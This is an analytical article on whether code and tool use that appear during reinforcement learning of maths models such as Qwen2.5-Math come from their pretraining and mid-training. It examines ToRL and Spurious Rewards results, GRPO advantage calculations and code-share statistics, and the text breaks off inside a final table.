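# How far tool use that emerges in reinforcement learning depends on the base model's pretraining and mid-training

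## Base models, outcome rewards and the claim that tool use emerges

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Such a model makes mistakes in long calculations, so developers often connect it to tools. For example, the model can write a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the result is added to the text before the model continues. A search engine can supply facts in the same way. Developers can teach tool use by training the model on many worked solutions that contain tool calls. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

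In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to train the base models of Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematical models, on 28,740 competition problems. The models had access to a Python interpreter. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing extra for using the interpreter. As training went on, the models wrote code in more of their answers, and more of that code ran without errors. In some answers, a model checked its prose reasoning against a program's result and corrected itself. Li and colleagues wrote that such abilities "emerge without explicit instruction, solely through reward-driven learning".

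Another possibility is that the model already wrote code for maths problems and the reward only made it do so more often. Most of the evidence for this reading comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (the version with seven billion parameters) used Python in 65% of its answers to a standard set of 500 maths problems. The share rose above 90% even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about when code is useful, so they cannot have taught the model that. The models in this study had no interpreter, so the result bears on ToRL only by inference. Still, the code share in ToRL started at 40%, under a prompt that asked for programs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations for why random rewards have this effect and treats the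 question as open.

Part of the disagreement is about what "emerge" means. In a weak sense, a behaviour emerges if nobody demonstrated it or rewarded it directly during reinforcement learning, and ToRL's main runs meet that standard if the prompt is disregarded. In a strong sense, it emerges only if the model did not have it before reinforcement learning. The deflationary reading conflicts only with the claim that tool use emerges in the strong sense, and testing that claim requires knowing what the model had already learned before reinforcement learning began.

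### The stages before the reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in a large body of text, mostly web pages with some books and program code. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 trillion pretraining tokens for the largest Llama 3 model and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. The network learns how such text tends to continue, so if many of the maths solutions in it include Python, the network becomes more likely to write Python when given a maths question.

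Mid-training continues pretraining on selected data, such as mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked solutions. The objective is still to predict the next token, whereas later stages change it (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, note that the field has no agreed definition of mid-training, and the amount of data is the most practical marker. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion, under 2% as many (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). According to Mo and colleagues, the proportion was 2% for the small model MiniCPM (1 trillion tokens, then 20 billion) and an eighth for Nemotron-4 (8 trillion, then 1 trillion). Mid-training therefore usually uses between tens of billions of tokens and about a trillion.

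A base model is the product of pretraining and, if there was any, mid-training. The name is misleading, because this training can already prepare the model for later stages. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and thinking traces (long written-out reasoning) to mid-training for this purpose. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that making even 1% of the training samples instruction data improves later reinforcement learning. A developer who goes straight from a base model to reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues did, skips the stage that usually contains the demonstrations, though the base model's data may already have included some.

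The skipped stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good responses so that it answers questions, where a base model might just continue the text. Tool use normally enters at this stage. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned their model on 776,000 maths examples before reinforcement learning, including some solutions that mix reasoning with tool calls. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did much the same for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math, using interpreter-assisted solutions to nearly 400,000 problems. ToRL started from the version without this tuning, which gives its claim some force.

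Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward comes last. The developer supplies questions with known answers, the model writes several responses to each, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reached it by careful algebra, a working program or a lucky guess.

### GRPO on a single question

Most of these experiments use the rewards to update the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO scores each response against other responses to the same question.

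Suppose the model writes four responses to one question and two of them are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO then gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation

The advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for the two correct responses and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for the two wrong ones. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation gets +0.87 and −0.87.) Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable. ToRL's rewards of 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in this example, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Changing the scale of the rewards has no effect because the advantage depends only on how responses in the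 group compare with each other.

Advantages within a group always sum to zero. If all four responses are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the question gives no push. The variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect response. GRPO also clips its updates, which stops the push on a token once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio. The example above leaves out clipping.

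This procedure gives every token in a response the same advantage, which matters a good deal for tool use. Suppose two of four responses are correct and both contain a Python program. One wrong response also contains a program, and the other is pure prose. Training makes two of the three code responses more likely, and the third code response and the only prose response less likely. On balance the model moves towards code, whether or not the programs helped it reach the right answers.

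GRPO can only reweight responses that the model actually produces. Li and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 128 questions, or 2,048 per batch. A habit that appeared in 1% of responses before training would show up about 20 times in such a batch, often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A habit that appeared in one response in a million would show up about once in 500 batches. So even if the emergence claim is right, the model must have had some prior tendency to use tools, and the dispute is over how much. A small one may be enough, because each round of training can build on the last.

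### Code reasoning and executed tool use

These papers use "code" for two different behaviours, and much of the evidence is about one while many of the claims are about the other.

In code reasoning, the model writes a program and then predicts its output without running it. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, gives an example in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B is asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model writes a few lines of Python that apply the distance formula, then a line of "output" reading 10.816653826391969, and then the final answer, 3√13. Both the decimal and the final answer are right, although the model generated the decimal one token at a time, like any other text.

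In executed tool use, an interpreter actually runs the program. During ToRL training, the system paused the model after each block of code, ran the block in an isolated environment, inserted the result into the text and let the model continue. One problem asked for the value of a sixth-degree polynomial at −2 by Horner's method, which evaluates polynomials step by step. The model's first program crashed, and the interpreter returned a one-line error message about a wrong data type. The model corrected the program, received a result and gave the correct value, 325.4.

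A crash shows how executed tool use differs from code reasoning. In code reasoning, the model predicts the program's output itself, so it sees no error message unless it makes one up, and a wrong prediction goes straight into the answer. When the program is executed, the model receives the real output or error message and has to use it. A habit of code reasoning would give a model a head start on turning a maths question into a program, but it is much less clear that it would teach the model to read a real result and repair a program that failed. Li and colleagues took their examples of repair from the later stages of training, and they did not count how often the base model, before reinforcement learning, fixes a program when it receives the same error message. The examples therefore show that the trained model can repair programs, but not where that ability came from.

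### The Qwen, Llama and OLMo families

Three families of models supply most of the evidence.

| Family | Maker | Specialised in mathematics? | Training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | No | No, weights only |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Alibaba | Yes | No, weights only |
| Llama 3 (with 3.1 and 3.2) | Meta | No | No, weights only |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | No | Yes, with code and checkpoints |

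Qwen2.5-Math, which ToRL used, differs from the other base models. Yang and colleagues started from the general Qwen2.5 base models and trained them further on more than 1 trillion tokens of mathematical material, including web pages, books, code repositories and synthetic question-and-answer pairs that an earlier, instruction-tuned maths model had generated. Tu and colleagues would probably class this as continued pretraining, since they reserve "mid-training" for a stage that keeps some of the original data mix and carries on the original learning-rate schedule. The distinction hardly matters for the question of where habits come from, because either way the base model was trained on a very large amount of selected text after pretraining and before any reward.

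Outsiders cannot check whether that dose contained maths questions followed by Python programs and their printed output, as in the distance example, because Alibaba has not released the corpus. Yang and colleagues describe interpreter-assisted solutions only at the instruction-tuning stage, which the base models never went through. Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, conjecture from the model's behaviour that it saw many such solutions in pretraining. Outsiders cannot check Llama's training data either. Ettinger and colleagues complain that all the leading open work on this kind of reinforcement learning builds on models whose makers do not reveal their pretraining or mid-training data.

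The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, built OLMo partly to fix this. It released OLMo 2's weights, full training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. With Olmo 3 it also released RL-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that researchers can study how the base model's data affects the result.

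The models marked "No" in the table's mathematics column were still trained on plenty of mathematics and code. Shao and colleagues describe Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 as not specifically optimised for mathematical reasoning during pretraining, which is fair as a contrast with Qwen2.5-Math. But Mo and colleagues list several synthetic maths datasets in the OLMo 2 mid-training mix, and put the largest Llama 3 model's data at about 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code. So if Llama and Qwen behave differently under the same reward, the presence of code in pretraining alone is unlikely to explain it. The form of that code, and whether it appeared next to maths questions, are more likely explanations.

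The strength of the claim that tool use emerges depends on whether the growth in tool use replicates with starting models of other families and sizes, whether the model already used tools under the same prompt before the first reward, and what correct rewards added that random ones would not have.

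## How often base models write code before any reinforcement learning

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues (first released in June 2025 and revised in February 2026), reports how often models write code before any reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues gave eight models MATH-500, the 500 maths problems behind the 65% figure, and recorded which responses contained Python and which were correct. The models had no interpreter, so the results cover code reasoning but not executed tool use.

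Their test for code is crude. When they track the share of responses with code during training, they count any response that contains the string "python". They presumably used the same test on the untrained models, since both measurements give 65.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. The test misses programs with no language label and wrongly counts prose answers that mention Python. These errors probably don't matter much, because the shares range from 0 to 98%.

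| Model | Stage | Code share | Correct with code | Correct in prose | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | Instruction-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% |
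| OLMo2-7B | Base | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% |

Shao and colleagues sort the models into three groups. In the two Qwen2.5-Math models, responses with code are right far more often than responses without it. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, the "Bad-Code" models, write code almost every time and are right less often when they do. The rest are "No-Code" models.

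Only five of the eight models in the table are base models. The other three, OLMo2-7B-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning) and both Llama models, are instruction-tuned. The two OLMo models are the most informative comparison because they share their pretraining. OLMo2-7B wrote no code, but its instruction-tuned version wrote code in 98.0% of its responses. Frequent code writing can therefore come from instruction tuning, which ToRL skipped, so how often an instruction-tuned model writes code is little guide to how often its base model does.

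The first version of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0% in the main text, 35.0% in a table and 29% in an appendix. Only 28.0% fits the other numbers. The model answered 325 problems with code and 175 without. Accuracies of 60.9% with code and 28.0% without give 198 and 49 correct answers, or 247 out of 500, which matches the overall score of 49.4%. An accuracy of 35.0% without code would put the overall score near 51.8%. Since 35.0% is also the share of responses without code, someone may have copied the wrong number into the table. In the abstract of the revised version, Shao and colleagues repeat that 65% of responses contained code but give no accuracy for those without it.

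### What the accuracy gap can show

The 33-point gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may not be entirely due to writing code, because the model wrote code for some problems and prose for others, and the problems were not randomly assigned. The ones it wrote code for may have been easier, or more like problems in its training data.

Code may also help by reducing repetition. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models do, and that responses with code often avoid the problem. A response that loops over the same phrase may never reach an answer, so some of the advantage of code could come from the program giving the response a natural end, apart from any help with the arithmetic.

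The evidence that code hurts the Bad-Code models is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it rests on few prose answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 39 problems in prose and got 24 right. OLMo2-7B-SFT's prose accuracy of 40.0% is four correct answers out of ten, so one more or one fewer would change it by ten points.

The zeros also don't prove that these models never write code. A behaviour that shows up in 0.2% of responses would be missing from a sample of 500 more than a third of the time, and a reward could still reinforce it over many training batches. Some of these models were also barely answering the questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.0% and OLMo2-7B 9.0%, which is hard to explain by weak mathematics alone. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that under one prompt, 94% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, contained no answer that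 the grading software could extract, and something similar may have happened here. If a base model produces other text instead of answering a question, the absence of Python is weak evidence of how it would solve the problem if it tried.

### A program with an invented output

One MATH-500 problem is to convert 999 to base six. Qwen2.5-Math-7B first explained in prose how to divide by 6 repeatedly, recording each remainder, until the quotient reaches 0, and then read the remainders backwards. It then proposed to implement this in Python "to get the accurate result". Its function collects the remainders in a list, reverses the list and joins the digits, and the program's last line prints the result for 999. (The paper's listing omits the divisor in one line, apparently because of a typesetting error.)

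Below the program, where an interpreter's output would go, the model wrote its own prediction, 4323, and gave that as its final answer. The correct answer is 4343, since 4 × 216 + 3 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 3 = 999. The method was sound, but the model got one digit of the output wrong.

Shao and colleagues then changed the number in the question. For 1000, the model wrote much the same function and correctly predicted its output, 4344. For 100, it was also right, with 244. For 998, it first did the division by hand, got 4342, and converted that back to 998 as a check. It wrote a program only after that, followed by an "output" of 4342, so the program contributed nothing to the answer.

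The base-six question is one of three randomly chosen MATH-500 questions that the paper shows in full. Another asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), and the model had already worked out the angle, π/2, before it wrote a program to "confirm" it. In the third, the distance problem described earlier, the program yields a decimal, but the model then gets the final answer of 3√13 by ordinary algebra. Both of these responses would have been correct without the program, while the base-six response, which relied on an invented output, was wrong. Three responses are too few to establish how often the program is unnecessary, but they show that the code share includes such cases.

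Shao and colleagues argue that code use in these models is "not merely superficial", mainly because it predicts correct answers well. They also point to the precision of some invented outputs, such as the long decimal in the distance problem.

### Forcing a response to start with Python

To test more directly whether code helps, Shao and colleagues made the models write it, forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The table below gives each model's new score on MATH-500 and the change from its overall accuracy in the first table.

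| Model | Change in points | Accuracy with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% |

They take this as support for their account because the models that were good at code reasoning improved when they had to use it, and most of the others got worse. This seems broadly right, and the result is better evidence than the accuracy gap because each model answers the same problems with and without the opening.

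However, the sentence must do something besides raising the code share. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, which left 39 prose responses that could switch to code. Even if all 24 correct answers among them had become wrong, the score would have dropped by 4.8 points. It dropped by 19.4, so most of the drop came from problems the model would have answered with code anyway. Perhaps responses that start with code skip the prose working that would otherwise come first, as in the base-six example, but the published accuracies cannot confirm that.

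The gains in Qwen2.5-Math are also slightly too large for the simple explanation. The 1.5B model is right 52.6% of the time when it writes code unprompted, but it reached 60.4% when forced to write code for every problem, including those it would otherwise have answered in prose.

It is also unclear where the sentence was placed. According to the paper, it was the first sentence of the model's response. In a later post, the Spurious Rewards team write that they added it to the user prompt, and they quote the same gains of 24.2 and 15.0 points. The difference matters because a model can ignore a request in the prompt, but it has to continue from an opening already in its response.

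Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code on its own, but its score rose when the opening sentence prompted it to, which shows that a model can have the ability to use code without the habit of writing it. The same prompting cut the larger Qwen2.5-7B's score by nearly half. Shao and colleagues say they cannot explain the difference and that the two models have the same pretraining data.

The losses in the Llama models may be less discouraging for tool use than they look. A model could do badly on the forced test because it wrote bad programs or because it predicted their outputs badly, and an interpreter would take over the predicting. A low score in this table is therefore weak evidence that a model would use a real interpreter badly.

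### How far the habit depends on the prompt

The share of responses in which a base model writes code can depend on the prompt. Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models Qwen's official system prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, and gave the other models no system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of responses and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 65.0%, but some of that difference could come from the instructions. The 40% share at the start of training in ToRL also came from the Qwen2.5-Math family, but with a different prompt and different problems.

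Accuracy, at least, varies a lot with the prompt. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and recorded how often the grading software could find an answer in the expected format.

| Prompt | Correct | Answer in readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The label "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| A long prompt with detailed format instructions | 61.6% | 93.1% |
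| A prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The best prompt was several lines of "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet...", the filler text that typesetters use to test layouts. It has nothing to do with mathematics, yet it beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points. Shao and colleagues report that other randomly picked filler text does not always help, which shows that the model responds erratically to prompts.

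Formatting explains only part of the variation. If the software marks every answer it can't read as wrong, then 63% of the readable answers were correct under the default prompt and 82% under the Latin one. The prompt with the most detailed format instructions produced the largest number of readable answers but ranked third in accuracy.

A sentence about Python raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points, but a passage with no relevant content raised it by more, which weakens the forced-Python result. Without a control, such as forcing responses to open with a neutral sentence, nobody can tell how much of the 15.0 points is due to Python. The losses in the Llama and Qwen2.5-7B models are harder to dismiss this way, though Shao and colleagues did not test the irrelevant passage on them.

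They also did not publish the code share for each prompt, which would show whether the Latin text works by drawing out more code or in some other way.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understate the model's performance before training, compared with Qwen's own figures or standardised evaluations. They attribute this to fixable choices such as the answer format, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. Some of Qwen's figures do come from prompts with worked examples, and Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing these with results obtained without examples is not entirely fair. Still, if such choices shift the starting score so much, they probably shift the starting code share too. The 65.0% is best treated as the code share under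 one default prompt, and another reasonable prompt might give a noticeably different figure.

### Where the habit may come from

Alibaba's documentation does not establish whether the base version of Qwen2.5-Math was trained on maths problems with Python solutions attached. Yang and colleagues mention interpreter-assisted solutions only for the instruction-tuned version. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) covers a sibling model built for programming and attributes its strength in mathematics partly to "the careful mixing of code and mathematical data during training". This shows that the Qwen team thought about combining the two, but not that they gave Qwen2.5-Math problems of this kind.

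The best indirect evidence comes from rewording. Shao and colleagues restated the base-six problem as one about someone who has 999 objects and wants to write that quantity using only the digits 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recognised that this meant base six, divided by powers of 6 in prose, and got 4343, the correct answer it had missed when it used code. It also used prose for 998 objects, which it got right, and for 100 objects, where it wrongly answered 204 after an expansion that adds up to 76. The mathematics was the same in each pair of questions, but the model wrote code only for the original wordings.

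Shao and colleagues infer that the model writes code when a question resembles training examples that came with code solutions, and they base their conjecture about its pretraining partly on this. The model's ability to cope when they change the numbers in a familiar question also supports this conjecture. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, goes further in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. He suspects that the training data included synthetic solutions produced with tools, on questions that match the benchmark's wording but use other numbers, though he notes that nobody can be sure without the training data. As a comparison for the long decimals, he reports that OpenAI's o3 without code got one of them right to about eight places, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model failed at the fourth.

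These are reasonable guesses, but the rewording test covers only one problem with three different numbers, and ordinary training data could also explain its result. Converting a number to another base is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so tutorials and code repositories must contain many functions like the one the model wrote. The phrase "base six equivalent" could therefore lead the model to write code where a story about objects might not, even without any specially made data. A test on geometry or probability problems, which appear less often as programming exercises, would help separate the two explanations. Contamination is a further complication, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

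Comparing Qwen2.5-Math with its parent, the general Qwen2.5, does not identify a single source of code use either. Among the smaller models, the general version wrote no code and the mathematical version wrote it 53.6% of the time, which could mean that the extra training created the habit. Among the larger models, the general version already wrote code 92.2% of the time, and the mathematical version wrote less but was right far more often when it did. The mathematical corpus may therefore have improved the accuracy of code reasoning more than its frequency, at least at the larger size.

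Llama 3 and OLMo 2 also had a lot of code and mathematics in their training data, yet the Llama Instruct models and OLMo2-7B wrote no Python on MATH-500. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model needs training data in which maths questions and programs appear side by side. Another possible explanation is that OLMo2-7B, which got 9.0% of the problems right, seldom wrote a proper solution of any kind.

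### Newer base models

Comparable figures on how often the base models of 2026 write code are hard to find. Recent work has focused on how the opening words of a response affect accuracy, a question close to the one behind the forced-Python test. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* took short openings that helped on mathematics and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Olmo-3-7B solved 51.6% with no opening, 62.4% when its response began with just a break in the text, and 70.0% when it began with the break and then "Okay". The gains were smaller for Olmo-3-32B (5 points), Qwen3-4B (7) and Qwen3-14B (4). On MATH-500, the openings did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without one.

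HumanEval asks for code, so these results measure how well a model programs when told to, not how often it writes a program to answer a mathematics question. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also experiments with openings, but only on Qwen3-4B. Repeating Shao and colleagues' count on Olmo 3 would take little compute, and because the Allen Institute publishes its training data, researchers could then search that data for the examples that led to any habit they found.

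## How a correctness reward moves a model between code and prose

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both wrote Python for most MATH-500 problems. A reward for correct answers then made the first model write code more often and the second less often, at least early in training. A short calculation that treats each model as choosing between code and prose, with a fixed chance of success for each, accounts for the difference.

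### A choice between two strategies

Suppose a model answers with code with probability p and in prose with probability 1 − p. Code gives the right answer at rate a_c and prose at rate a_l (l for language). If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is:

J = p × a_c + (1 − p) × a_l

A network does not store p directly. It computes a score z, called a logit, which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives p = 0.88. Training adjusts z, so the question is how J changes when z changes. A small rise in p changes J by (a_c − a_l) times that rise, and a small rise in z changes p by p(1 − p) times that rise. Multiplying the two gives the gradient:

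dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(a_c − a_l)

GRPO estimates this gradient from sampled responses and moves the parameters along it. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. The sign of the accuracy gap, a_c − a_l, determines whether the model comes to use code more or less often, and the factor p(1 − p) affects how fast. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the model uses both strategies equally often and falls to zero when it uses only one, because a group of responses that all use the same strategy contains no comparison between code and prose.

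The table below applies the formula to the starting rates that Shao and colleagues measured. It also includes a hypothetical model that writes code in one of every thousand responses and would gain a great deal from writing it more often.

| Model | p(1 − p) | Accuracy gap | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.228 | +0.329 | +0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.249 | +0.354 | +0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.072 | −0.216 | −0.016 |
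| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 0.020 | −0.190 | −0.004 |
| Invented model, p = 0.001 | 0.001 | +0.500 | +0.0005 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gradient is 0.65 × 0.35 × (0.609 − 0.280) = 0.075. Code use should grow in the two Math models and shrink in Qwen2.5-7B, where the change should be slower at first. The invented model has the largest gap in the table, but its gradient is 150 times smaller than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's.

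The code share p changes even more slowly than the logit z, because converting a change in z into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again. While code is rare, its share grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current size. For the same accuracy gap, it grows about a hundred times more slowly at 0.1% than at 1%.

Demonstrations don't have this problem. If a developer trains the model on a worked solution that uses code, the objective is to maximize log p, whose gradient with respect to z is 1 − p. For the invented model, that gradient is 0.999, about 2,000 times the gradient from the reward. This would help explain why instruction tuning could take OLMo2-7B from no code to 98.0%, a change that would be hard to make with an outcome reward.

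Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found the same contrast in a simulated choice among 50 options, two of them rewarded. When the starting probabilities were very uneven, ten updates of the kind used to train on demonstrations made the two rewarded options equally likely. Reward-based updates favoured whichever of the two was already more likely.

That last result shows how code's share could grow even if code is no more accurate than prose. With more than two strategies, the gradient for each strategy's logit is its share times the difference between its accuracy and the model's average accuracy. Suppose a model writes code 60% of the time and prose 30%, and both are right 80% of the time. The other 10% of its responses ramble and never reach an answer. The average accuracy is 0.72, so the gradient is 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 for code and 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024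 for prose. Both gain at the expense of the rambling responses, but code gains more because it was more common. Something like this could have happened in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since the grading software could not find an answer in about a fifth of its responses under the default prompt.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses the same p and the same pair of success rates for every question, but a model writes code much more often for some kinds of question than for others, which can make the result badly wrong. In the following invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard.

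| Questions | Code share | Correct with code | Correct in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| All together | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Prose scores ten points higher than code on both easy and hard questions. Code scores 30 points higher overall only because the model uses it mostly on the easy ones. The pooled figures give a gradient towards code of +0.075, the same as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but within each kind of question the gradient is −0.009. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so it would push this model towards prose.

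The 33-point gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also comes from pooled rates. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a comparison within questions. They drew 144 responses to each question from Qwen2.5-Math models, estimated the accuracy of code and of prose on each question, and averaged over questions. On MATH-500, prose started ahead of code, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. This reversal doesn't show that the original gap came from the choice of questions, because the two teams also used different prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 59.7% on MATH-500 with Nguyen and colleagues' prompt and sampling settings and 49.4% in Shao and colleagues' study, so its prose may have been better in Nguyen and colleagues' setup.

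The success rates of code and prose also change during training, because a correctness reward reinforces better programs and better prose derivations as well as shifting the balance between the two strategies. If code starts out ahead but prose improves faster, prose can overtake it, and the share of code responses will then start to fall.

The reward acts only on the training questions. Both teams trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths problems, so the gap between code and prose on those problems is the one that matters. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, a shift towards prose in training can carry over to test questions where code would have worked better.

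### The code share during training

Shao and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, drawing 16 responses to each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code share first rose sharply, to around 90% in roughly 15 steps, as the formula predicts. It then fell gradually as the model's prose became more accurate. By step 150 the model used code for 237 of the 500 test problems (47.4%), well below its starting share.

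The published breakdown implies that at step 150 the model got about 74% of its code answers and about 82% of its prose answers right, which fits the idea that the gap had changed sign. With these rates, the formula gives a gradient of −0.02, so the code share should have kept falling. The rates are again pooled and have the same weakness as the starting ones, but here they at least agree with the direction the code share was moving.

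The code share fell under the correctness reward in both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, and the formula gives the right direction for both. But it implies that the decline in OLMo2-7B-SFT should have started very slowly, because a model that writes code 98% of the time produces few prose responses to reinforce.

The models that wrote no code before reinforcement learning did not start writing it during training. Shao and colleagues suggest that they probably never learned the skill in pretraining. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-1.5B poorly, since its score rose when the researchers forced it to begin with a sentence about Python. A simpler explanation is that the sampled responses contained no code for the reward to reinforce.

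The early rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gives a rough estimate of how rare code can be at the start and still become common within a run. If the step size and accuracy gap stayed as they were in that run, a model that started with a code share of 1% would need about 150 steps to reach 50%, and one that started at 0.1% would need about 1,400. The runs lasted 300 steps. These estimates extrapolate from a single rise and ignore the noise in small samples, so at most their order of magnitude is reliable. They still suggest that models with no code in a sample of 500 responses could differ greatly in how likely they are to adopt it during training.

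#### A run in which code only declined

Nguyen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a correctness reward, for 500 steps, and used the same test for code. In their runs, the code share fell steadily, without first rising sharply, until the models wrote almost everything in prose.

The reported accuracy figures explain the difference reasonably well. Prose was initially more accurate than code on both the training problems and MATH-500, so the formula predicts a decline in code use from the beginning. The reward also depended on format as well as correctness. A correct boxed answer earned 1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5, and any other failure −1. If code responses left out the box more often than prose responses did, this would have pushed the models further towards prose.

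On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, code started ahead of prose, but the models switched to prose there too. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to interference between questions, where the model learned on the training problems that prose works and then also used it on problems where it works less well. They found that accuracy then dropped on the problems that had benefited from code.

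The effect of losing code is harder to see in the overall Minerva scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Nguyen and colleagues connect this drop to the loss of code. However, pass@256 also fell on MATH-500, from 96.0% to 92.8%, where code had no initial advantage. Losing code can therefore explain at most part of the drop, and measuring how much would require a run that kept the code share constant.

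### How much of the gain comes from switching

To find out how much switching between code and prose contributed to the gains, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into four groups by whether the model used code or prose on each one before and after training. They then calculated each group's share of the extra correct answers.

Problems where the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from code to prose. Shao and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from eliciting the right strategy.

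These percentages are averages over several kinds of reward, including random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. The published breakdown for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is enough to calculate the figures for the correct reward alone.

| Before → after training | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Share of gain, correct reward | Share of gain, average of five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | 63.6% | 72.1% | 10% | 11.6% |
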